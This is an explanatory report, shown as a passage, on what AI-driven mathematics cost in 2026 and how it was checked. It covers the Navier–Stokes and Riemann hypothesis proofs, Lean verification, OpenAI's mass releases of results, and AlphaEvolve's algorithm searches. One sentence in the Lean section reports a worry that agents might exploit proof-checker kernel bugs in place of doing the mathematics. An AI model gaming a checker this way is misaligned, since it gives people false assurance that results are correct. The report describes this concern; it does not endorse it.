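OpenAI presented the run as an evaluation of the new model and said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of progress. An unsolved problem makes an unusually convincing test because the model can't have memorized the answer. The public can also understand the result more easily than a gain of a few points on a benchmark. OpenAI sells access to its models and competes for customers, staff and investors, so it could expect to gain from such a demonstration, though nobody outside the company can say how much. If OpenAI thought the run had a 20% chance of success, success had to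 be worth about $33 million to justify the run at customer prices, and less at OpenAI's own cost.

OpenAI made its attempt when it did because of its rivalry with Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too". The rumor was partly wrong. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used AI models to prove a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth external force, but hadn't solved the Millennium problem. Even a false report that a problem has been solved makes it look more solvable, and so makes a larger budget look reasonable. Willison suggests that news of an unpublished solution may now be enough to make people spend millions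 of dollars trying to reach a solution first.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept their drafts in Codex, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had benefited from them. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It recognizes their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. The question affects the evaluation as well as credit, because a model that had learned from the drafts would have had an advantage on the test.

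### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for numbers s greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers in a standard way. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of 1/2.

The zeros matter because they control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A smooth formula estimates the number of primes below any number x, and the hypothesis limits the error to roughly the square root of x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees an estimate within about 1.1 million of the true count. A generalized version gives a similar limit for primes within sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

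In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but the company didn't expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's timeline of the successful attempt, which starts on October 6 with an idea from OpenAI's latest release of mathematical results and ends on November 16 with a proof of the generalized version. Alpöge made the proof public on November 20.

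According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, almost all of the 377 results in OpenAI's October release came from a simple prompt, whereas Alpöge used his knowledge of the subject to steer Claude through many rounds. He chose which ideas to combine and the setting in which to try them. By his own account, he could then no longer keep up with Claude.

Expert guidance like this may save a great deal of computation, since it rules out approaches that agents would otherwise have to try. Grey Enlightenment points out in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing he used for the Riemann proof, so we can't tell how much the guidance saved. The proof's length doesn't reveal the token count either, because the proof leaves out failed attempts. The Riemann proof could have cost less or more than the Navier–Stokes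 run.

Alpöge's reasons also seem to have been more personal. He said the problem had fascinated him since childhood, and Anthropic had made no official announcement as of the day of the release. He could pursue the problem on this scale because he worked for the company that owns the model.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, but no proof that a person could read. Claude's attempts to write one had come to more than 250,000 pages, and he judged them unfit to publish. At ten pages a day, 250 days a year, a referee would need a century to read them.

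A Lean proof can still mislead. The code may prove a slightly different statement from the one in the headline, or it may rest on an extra assumption buried in one of its files. The kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each step, may have a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that people began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this without being told to.

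The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of them, including one by Breitner, come with formal proofs that they never accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound.

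Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard assumptions, and that one independent checker verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The checking cost k in the cost-of-pass formula was therefore close to zero, although a person would have needed a lifetime to read the argument.

This took preparation that most results don't get. Volunteers had spent years building Mathlib, and dozens of them joined within hours because the problem was famous. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to such announcements, notes that only about 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with any Lean code, and that in many cases nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came with both Lean code and a written argument, but people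 still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the official problem. Three of the October papers without Lean code turned out to contain a sign error, and their authors have withdrawn them.

### What is a proof worth if nobody can read it?

A proof establishes that a theorem is true even if no one has read or understood it. Many papers had proved results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized version. In 1976, Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalized hypothesis was true. Every result that depends on the version Alpöge proved now holds without that assumption.

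Proving the Riemann hypothesis adds less certainty than it seems to, because most mathematicians already believed it, and since 2002 there has been a fast prime test that doesn't assume it. The Navier–Stokes answer was more surprising. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed those equations had a singularity.

Mathematicians usually hope that a proof of a famous conjecture will bring new methods for other problems, but they can't use a method they can't follow. Competition makes unreadable proofs more likely, because a company whose rival may be days behind has a reason to claim the result first and explain it later. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed after the Navier–Stokes announcements that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way that others can understand.

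It may not have to wait long. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length, and a 300,000-line version meant for readers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted the 76,000-line version. A checked proof is a good starting point for simplification because the checker immediately rejects any shortcut that breaks the argument, so a model can make many attempts without a person having to read them all.

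The shorter code does not yet explain the proof. Rubinstein's own guide for human readers runs to 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, none of which it fully proves. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves out the proof of a key estimate. Two weeks after the release, mathematicians had an outline of the argument, but the hardest parts existed only as code.

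The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance but said that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous. The institute's prize rules rest on correctness and on the broad acceptance that comes with understanding, so verification in Lean meets only part of the standard. Mathematicians will have to do the rest, with or without AI, and estimates of inference cost don't include their time.

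The proof would demonstrate what AI can do even if nobody read it. Mowshowitz notes that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a solution around 2035. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who argued that people could explain earlier successes by saying that AI had solved the famous problems that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky said this explanation no longer worked, because the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. His argument about the choice of problem is strong, but the proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone, because an expert who had prepared for this problem since his student days chose the direction.

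## Open mathematical problems solved for hundreds of dollars each

Navier–Stokes was unusually expensive. AI models solved hundreds of other open problems in 2026, and the computing for a typical solution cost a few hundred dollars, according to the available figures. Those figures mostly cover successful attempts, so they understate the full cost of getting a solution.

### The unit distance conjecture

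In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n such pairs, and a suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the maximum number of pairs grows like n^(1+ε), with ε shrinking to zero as n grows. On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain has no practical use, since n^0.014 reaches 10 only when n has 72 digits, but the result contradicts what most specialists had believed for almost 80 years.

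Erdős's grid relies on the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries create more unit distances. Number theorists knew these systems well but hadn't expected them to matter for a question about points in the plane. OpenAI was testing the model, which it hadn't built for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős's problems.

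News reports gave the cost as under $1,000. One of them, *GPT-Next Solves an 80-Year-Old Math Problem for Less Than $1,000*, relied on the newsletter Latent Space, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a cost. The figure is believable because it fits the prices OpenAI gave for later results, but it is second-hand and may cover only the successful attempt.

After the proof was confirmed, OpenAI reran its models on the problem with different amounts of test-time compute and plotted their success rate against compute. Few companies have published such a curve for a single research problem. But OpenAI chose this problem because a model had already solved it, so the curve overstates how often the models would solve the others in the collection.

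### Ten results for $2,000

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems whose main results hadn't improved for at least a decade. One solution was a proof that there are non-sofic groups, which are infinite systems of symmetries that can't be approximated by rearrangements of finite sets. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the price of Sol, a model OpenAI already sold, or about $200 per solution on average. This doesn't include writing the papers or translating the proofs into Lean.

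OpenAI called the ten results a selection but didn't disclose in its announcement how many other problems it paid to attempt. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumor from number theorist Frank Calegari's blog that OpenAI had tried about 500. If that is true and every attempt cost $200, OpenAI spent $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. The rumor is unconfirmed, but the calculation shows how failed attempts can raise the cost per solution far above the cost of a single successful attempt.

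### 372 results from 4,000 problems

OpenAI disclosed more about its next release, 722 papers on 372 problems, which it published on October 6, 2026. (Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results.) It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chat service. A single agent produced almost every result, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

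Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release for the research group Paradigm 3 in *On mass-produced math*. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. They estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses 1 to 20 million tokens and costs, "very very roughly", $100 to $1,000. AISI allowed agents more than that for a single hacking exercise.

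The most celebrated result in the release was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Under the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the zeta function has no zeros with real part above some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI's model proved that 7/8 is such a number. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. OpenAI says the proof didn't come from its standard procedure, and it hasn't disclosed the procedure it used instead. Leech and colleagues infer that the proof took far more than three hours of computing.

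OpenAI's published average limits how much more this proof could have cost only if it is a mean and includes the proof. In that case, at $300 per result, all 372 results together cost about $112,000, so no single one could have cost more than that.

### The cost including failures

If each of the 4,000 attempts cost $300, the total would be $1.2 million, or about $5,100 for each of the 234 full solutions. That is 17 times the price of one attempt, because only about 6% of the attempts led to a full solution.

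Both parts of this supposition are guesses. The $300 is near the middle of Paradigm 3's range on a logarithmic scale. At $100 per attempt, a full solution costs $1,700, and at $1,000 it costs $17,000. The other guess is that failures cost as much as successes, although OpenAI's average covers only the problems on which the model made progress. A model may stop early on a problem it can't solve, or it may use its full token budget. If failed attempts cost three times as much as successful ones, the $5,100 estimate rises to about $14,000.

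Even so, $1.2 million is less than a fifth of the $6.5 million a customer would have paid for the Navier–Stokes work. A mathematics department could pay $5,100 from an ordinary research grant. It would get more for its money if its members could predict which problems the model could solve, because doubling the success rate halves the cost of a solution.

Success rates depend heavily on who picks the problems, so differences between the reported rates may have little to do with the models. Leech and colleagues compare the 372 successes in 4,000 attempts (about 9%) with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The August rumor implies 2%.

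### Binder's estimates

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to estimate costs across problems. Binder estimated how many arithmetic operations the AI companies' chips performed on each problem and converted these into dollars. The published figures imply a rate of about $4 per 10^18 operations. They cover only inference on the problem, not training the model, which the companies would have paid for anyway. The ranges in the table below come from applying the same rate to Binder's lowest and highest operation counts.

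| Work | Problems with data | Mean cost | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a solution | 9 | $110 | $7 to $330 |
| Translating a proof into Lean | 49 | $940 | $10 to $8,200 |
| Navier–Stokes, finding the solution | 1 | $2.7 million | – |

Binder calls these numbers highly uncertain. AI companies don't publish how many operations they use, and they only sometimes release data that would let outsiders work it out. Nine problems are also a small sample, and the companies chose which problems to release data on. It wouldn't be surprising if the $110 figure were off by a factor of five, but that error would be small compared with the gap between it and Navier–Stokes, which cost about 24,000 times as much.

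Translating a proof into Lean cost more than eight times as much as finding it. Running a proof checker costs almost nothing, but someone first has to write out every step of the proof in a form the checker can read. Only apparent solutions need translating, so translation adds just $940 to the $5,100 above. The total is about $6,000 for a computer-checked solution, as long as most of the apparent solutions are correct.

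Binder assumes that solving one of these problems would take a mathematician at least as much work as an ordinary paper, about 0.37 years of full-time research. If a year of a mathematician's time costs $150,000 (an invented but reasonable figure), that work costs about $55,000. The AI's $110 is about 1/500 of that, and its $5,100 per solution with failed attempts included is about 1/11. But the human figure leaves out failed attempts, and mathematicians had been failing at some of these problems for decades.

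### How important the problems were

Low prices would mean little if the models had solved only problems that nobody cared about. It was reasonable to suspect this in October 2025, when OpenAI announced solutions to ten Erdős problems. The answers were already in the literature, but the problems were so obscure that few people had noticed.

Binder ranked open problems by importance, measured by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Mathematicians had historically solved about 1% of the top 300 each year, but almost a third were solved in these six months.

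Ranking by mentions favors problems with a well-known name, and much-discussed problems aren't always hard. Still, the share solved was roughly the same at every level of the ranking except in the top ten, where five were solved. Binder thinks luck or extra effort may explain those five. The count includes solutions at any price, so it doesn't show that all 32 were cheap to solve.

Most of the cheap results are proofs or disproofs of general statements. This counts against another suspicion, that AI models mainly find counterexamples, which a computer can often search for cheaply. Explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of the problems people had solved over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in the October release.

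### Access to the model or a larger budget?

Once a good enough model existed, one agent needed only a few hours to solve each of hundreds of the problems that experts had failed to solve for longest. If peak capability depended mainly on spending, those problems should have needed the largest budgets. Only OpenAI had that model in October. A mathematician with a $5,000 grant couldn't have bought the same results, because OpenAI hadn't released the model.

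The model's secrecy caused conflict. TechSpot reports that a group of mathematicians OpenAI had helped assemble asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI refused, saying it needs such tests to develop its tools.

The newest model wasn't always necessary. After the August release, two models already on sale, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, also proved that non-sofic groups exist, working in their ordinary chat interfaces. Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that often the only obstacle is that nobody has asked the right question. He has a point, but the people who asked Sol and Fable knew from OpenAI's announcement that a model could solve this problem. OpenAI had to find that out by trying many problems. A company that can afford thousands of attempts therefore still has an advantage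 over someone who can afford ten, even when each attempt is cheap.

Larger budgets may still be useful, because the average cost of a success depends on how much the model is allowed to spend. If OpenAI stopped each attempt after several hours, every solution it found would be cheap, and any problem that needed a week of computing would count as a failure. If mathematical problems have token thresholds, as hacking tasks do, the model would solve some of the roughly 3,600 problems without a result if it had a larger budget. It may be unable to solve others at any price, and OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that would distinguish the two groups.

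Such an experiment could still be worth paying for. Suppose ten times the budget adds ten percentage points to the success rate, a little less than AISI measured on FrontierMath. Spending $3,000 instead of $300 on each of the 4,000 problems would cost an extra $10.8 million and solve about 400 more, at $27,000 each. That is about five times the average cost of the first 234 solutions, but well below the $55,000 assumed above for a mathematician's paper.

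The hardest problems provide the best evidence that large runs still matter. OpenAI used a team of thousands for Navier–Stokes and departed from its standard procedure for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders can't tell whether it did so because the cheap method had failed or because it wanted these results too badly to wait and see if that method would work.

### Reading costs more than solving

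Someone still has to understand the proofs. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, criticizing it and using it in their own work. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to the October release, which they call industrial pollution. They argue that human attention is the scarce resource, and that hundreds of unread papers make it harder to find the few that deserve it.

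A rough calculation supports them on the cost. If a specialist needs a week to understand one paper, 722 papers take about 14 years of specialists' time. At $120 an hour, that is about $3.5 million, almost three times the assumed cost of producing all the results. Reading the papers may therefore cost more than producing them, and the mathematicians who read them don't work for OpenAI. The company has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the major results.

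DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they call the results dead artifacts. By August, mathematicians had written at least five papers building on the unit distance disproof, including one that refutes another well-known conjecture. Number theorists began explaining the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks. But these are the most famous results, which would have attracted readers anyway. It may take years for anyone to read an obscure paper in the middle of the release.

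The value of the cheap results depends on that reading, because few of them are useful as they stand. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, but by so little that he doesn't expect anyone to adopt it soon. He does expect practical benefits if mathematicians absorb the ideas in all 372. Alternatively, he says, AI models could take over the understanding and the applications too, which would require more spending on inference.

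## AlphaEvolve and the search for better algorithms

Unlike most of the 2026 proofs, a better algorithm can start saving money as soon as it is installed, and it saves more each time the program runs. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, looks for such algorithms by having language models repeatedly rewrite a program, building on the versions that score best. One of its discoveries was running in Google's data centers by May 2024, and any Google Cloud customer has been able to use the system since July 2026.

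### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a starting program and a scorer, both as code. Markers in the starting program show which parts AlphaEvolve may change. The program has to run, but it can perform very poorly. The scorer runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. The user can also add instructions, equations or relevant papers.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

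1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, and a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt that asks for an improvement.
3. A language model replies with a change, usually a passage of the parent's code and a new passage to replace it.
4. The scorer runs the changed program.
5. The new program enters the database with its score, and the loop starts again.

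The database favors good programs but also keeps varied ones. If it kept only the best program, the models would keep refining one idea, and a program with a mediocre score may contain a trick that improves a later one. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one that produced many proposals and a stronger one that produced fewer but better ones. The scorer can also work in stages, so that programs that fail a small test don't use up compute on a larger one.

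Novikov and colleagues tested whether the database mattered by giving the models the same starting program every time. On both problems they tried, this version did worse than the full system with the same amount of computing. Attempts that build on earlier ones can therefore beat independent attempts, at least when scores show which attempts are worth building on.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

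AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the method taught in school takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method to the blocks, and again to each product of two blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

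A computer can search for better methods numerically. It starts with random coefficients for a method with, say, 48 multiplications and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve's starting program was a standard search of this kind. The scorer ran each candidate program from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications the program reached and how often it reached that number. The scorer also rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number to make sure the method was exact.

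The standard search may settle on a coefficient such as 0.37, which can't be rounded without breaking the method. One of the models' changes penalized coefficients far from a whole or half number and increased the penalty's weight during the run. Other changes added random noise, which helps a search leave a poor solution, and replaced the procedure for adjusting the coefficients. A changed program that scored well could become the starting point for the next, and the final version took 15 such changes. AlphaEvolve's programs improved the record for 14 sizes of matrix. For 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, they found a method with 48 multiplications.

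Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents its 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices as an improvement on the best method known "in this setting". The qualification is needed because a formula in *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) uses only 46 multiplications. That formula requires a × b to always equal b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so it doesn't work when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. The 48-multiplication method does work on blocks, and for a large matrix cut into 16 of them it needs one block multiplication fewer than Strassen's 49, a saving of about 2% before counting any extra additions.

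Later work confirmed and improved the method. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, converted it into an equivalent method that uses only fractions and so works in many more settings. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) refined it further. But Dumas and colleagues mention in a footnote that a similar result had appeared before AlphaEvolve's, which makes Google's claim to be first less secure. None of Google's reported savings come from this method.

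### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

The matrix result was one success on a problem that Google chose. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve more broadly in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They tried it on 67 problems and reported the failures as well as the successes. Most of the problems involved finding the best object by some measure, such as the densest packing of shapes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others.

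In most of these experiments, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that searched for the object within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, instead of writing down the object itself. One fairly expensive call to a language model could therefore start a cheap search through millions of candidates on ordinary processors. On an easy problem, improving a known bound on a constant, the cheapest way to beat the record was to run a small model many times, for a few dollars in total. The small model needed about twice as many calls as the large one, but its tokens cost 15 to 30 times less, so each success was roughly 7 to 15 times cheaper. On a harder problem in finite geometry, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions, so running it more times would not have saved money.

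Expert advice made a large difference. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for small sets with a certain property in a grid of q² points. Without a hint, it found sets that left out only on the order of q·log q points. When the researchers told it that leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, which is far more for large q, but not how to do it, it immediately found such sets. This makes it more plausible that a rumor of a solution can be useful to a competitor, as in the Navier–Stokes race.

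Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. The results OpenAI's models produced in 2026 go well beyond this. However, those models write proofs, while AlphaEvolve searches for objects and programs that a computer can score.

### Savings in Google's data centers

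Google applied the same loop to software it runs constantly. Each gain in the table is relative to code that engineers or compilers had already optimized.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | Rule already in use | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| Block sizes in a matrix routine for training Gemini | Rule written by experts | Routine 23% faster, training time 1% shorter |
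| FlashAttention, a routine used when running AI models | Compiler's optimized code for one model | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | Engineers' optimized design | Unnecessary bits removed |

The first result is the best supported. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept new jobs, even if half of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short rule that reduces this waste. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

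−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job normally goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms penalize imbalance. A machine where the job would take half of both resources scores −3. One where it would take a tenth of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory scores −5.8, because the job would use up memory much faster than processors. Google tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't seen, then installed it across all its data centers and measured the 0.7% there.

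The other gains are narrower. The matrix routine became 23% faster but shortened training by only 1%, so it must have accounted for about 5% of training time. The search took days and replaced several months of engineering work according to the white paper, but only weeks of work according to Google's announcement. The FlashAttention figure applies to a single model configuration. Software used later in the chip design process had independently found the same simplification, so AlphaEvolve's main contribution there was to find it earlier.

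### Why 0.7% can be worth more than 10.4%

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing. If a new rule recovers 0.7% of its computing capacity, the company saves $70 million a year, provided it would otherwise have bought that extra capacity. It pays for the search once and keeps the whole saving.

The French-based logistics company FM Logistic got a far larger percentage improvement from AlphaEvolve. Its staff ride electric trucks to collect goods from more than 17,700 locations in a Polish warehouse the size of eight football fields. According to FM Logistic (2026), the task was to group orders in batches of 16 to minimize travel. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria (2026) report in *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* that the new program cut travel by 10.4% compared with the company's own optimized version and saves more than 15,000 km a year. FM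 Logistic now uses the program.

FM Logistic hasn't said what those kilometers are worth, but labour costs allow an estimate. Visit World's *Poland remains the EU's lowest cost labor market* puts the average Polish labour cost in 2025 at €19.10 an hour. If the trucks average 6 km/h indoors, including corners and traffic, each kilometer costs €3.18 in labour and the annual saving is about €48,000. At 10 km/h, it would be about €29,000. An upper estimate, using 4 km/h and the average EU labour cost of €34.90 an hour (Eurostat, cited in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus remains at lower end of EU labour market despite cost rise*, 2026), would be €131,000. These figures leave out electricity, wear on the trucks and the value of faster deliveries.

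The warehouse's 10.4% saving is 15 times Google's 0.7% in percentage terms, but it is worth only about €48,000 a year. Saving 0.7% of a $10 billion bill is worth $70 million, more than a thousand times as much. If 15,000 km was 10.4% of the operators' travel, they used to travel about 144,000 km a year, which costs about €460,000 at €3.18 per kilometer. Even eliminating all of this travel would save less than 1% of the $70 million.

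This difference determines how much each company should spend on searching. At ten percentage points per tenfold increase in spending, the best budget is about $3 million for the computing company and about €2,000 for the warehouse, counting only one year's savings. FM Logistic could justify spending more if it used the program elsewhere, and it plans to try this at other high-volume sites. Very few companies have a $10 billion computing bill, though, and several of those that do also build the strongest AI models.

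### New uses in 2026

By May 2026, Google and its partners had applied AlphaEvolve well beyond data centers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved DeepConsensus, a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, and that this reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. PacBio, which makes sequencing machines, can benefit from the improvement each time a customer sequences a genome.

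AlphaEvolve improved an AI model that plans how much power each plant on an electricity grid should supply. The share of the model's plans that were feasible, meaning they respected the grid's physical limits, rose from 14% to over 88%. Infeasible plans need costly repair afterwards. A feasible plan isn't always the cheapest, and Kohli, in *AlphaEvolve updates*, describes the benefit to power grids as a potential that Google has demonstrated in simulations. The improvement could become very valuable because grid operators solve this problem continually, but nobody has yet reported savings on a real grid.

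Schrödinger, a company that makes chemistry software, used AlphaEvolve to speed up models that predict the forces between atoms roughly fourfold. Drug researchers use these models to screen molecules. Inside Google, AlphaEvolve found a way for the Spanner database to write 20% less extra data to storage. It also took two days to find better rules for which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months.

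### What a search costs

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all Google Cloud customers on July 9, 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Google supplies the language models, the database and the software that writes the prompts. Customers write the scorer and run it on their own machines, so they pay for testing the candidates on top of whatever Google charges. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no price.

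The number of candidate programs is easier to find. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) report that the retailer Coolblue improved its demand forecasts by over 5% in 200 iterations. The payments company Klarna tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and doubled the training speed of one of its AI models.

These counts allow a rough cost estimate. Suppose the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 5,000 for each proposal. Google's price is unknown, but Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens are a reasonable substitute. At those prices, one proposal would cost 36 cents, a search of 200 proposals $72, and a search of 6,000 about $2,200. The token counts are guesses, but even if they were ten times too low, the larger search would cost only about $22,000.

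Running the candidates can cost almost nothing or far more than the tokens. If each of 6,000 programs runs for a minute on a processor that rents for five cents an hour, the total is $5. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours on a single candidate. On AI chips that rent for $2 an hour (another assumed price), 6,000 such tests would cost $1.2 million, more than 500 times the token bill. Testing in stages would reduce that cost considerably, since weak programs would fail early. A company that saves $70 million a year would recover the full $1.2 million in about a week.

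People's time is the remaining cost. Georgiev and colleagues typically needed no more than a few hours to set up a mathematical problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Both can be true, because one experiment can be quick to set up even if it takes many to learn what to ask for. At $120 an hour, a month of an engineer's time costs about $19,000, nearly nine times the estimated token bill for a search as large as Klarna's. For a project like FM Logistic's, cheaper tokens would hardly change the total cost.

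### Open versions that need fewer attempts

Anyone can now run a similar search without Google by using ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Sakana tested it on one of AlphaEvolve's problems, fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reports that the system beat AlphaEvolve's solution after testing fewer than 150 programs, whereas earlier systems typically needed thousands.

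ShinkaEvolve reduces the number of programs it needs to test in several ways. Before running a new program, it compares the code with that of earlier programs. If the code nearly matches an earlier program's, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and the system discards the program if it isn't. When choosing parents, it favors programs that score well but have few descendants, so that the search doesn't keep returning to the same one. It also tracks which language models have produced the largest improvements and uses those more often. Every few rounds, a model summarizes what has worked and adds recommendations to the prompt.

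At 36 cents per proposal, 150 proposals cost $54, while 6,000 cost about $2,200. The saving is much larger if each candidate takes 100 hours of AI chip time to test, because 150 tests would then cost $30,000 instead of $1.2 million. The count of 150 leaves out proposals that the system discards before running them, so it understates the number of tokens more than the number of tests. Lange and colleagues also knew a good score to beat, and a system that needs 150 tests to pack circles may need many more on a company's own code.

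*CodeEvolve* (2025), another open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, using models anyone can download. Google may have improved AlphaEvolve since its 2025 results, but these comparisons suggest that a customer with a good scorer doesn't need Google for the search. Google has a greater advantage in the software it can apply AlphaEvolve to, because no outsider can optimize Google's data centers.

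### How far to trust the gains

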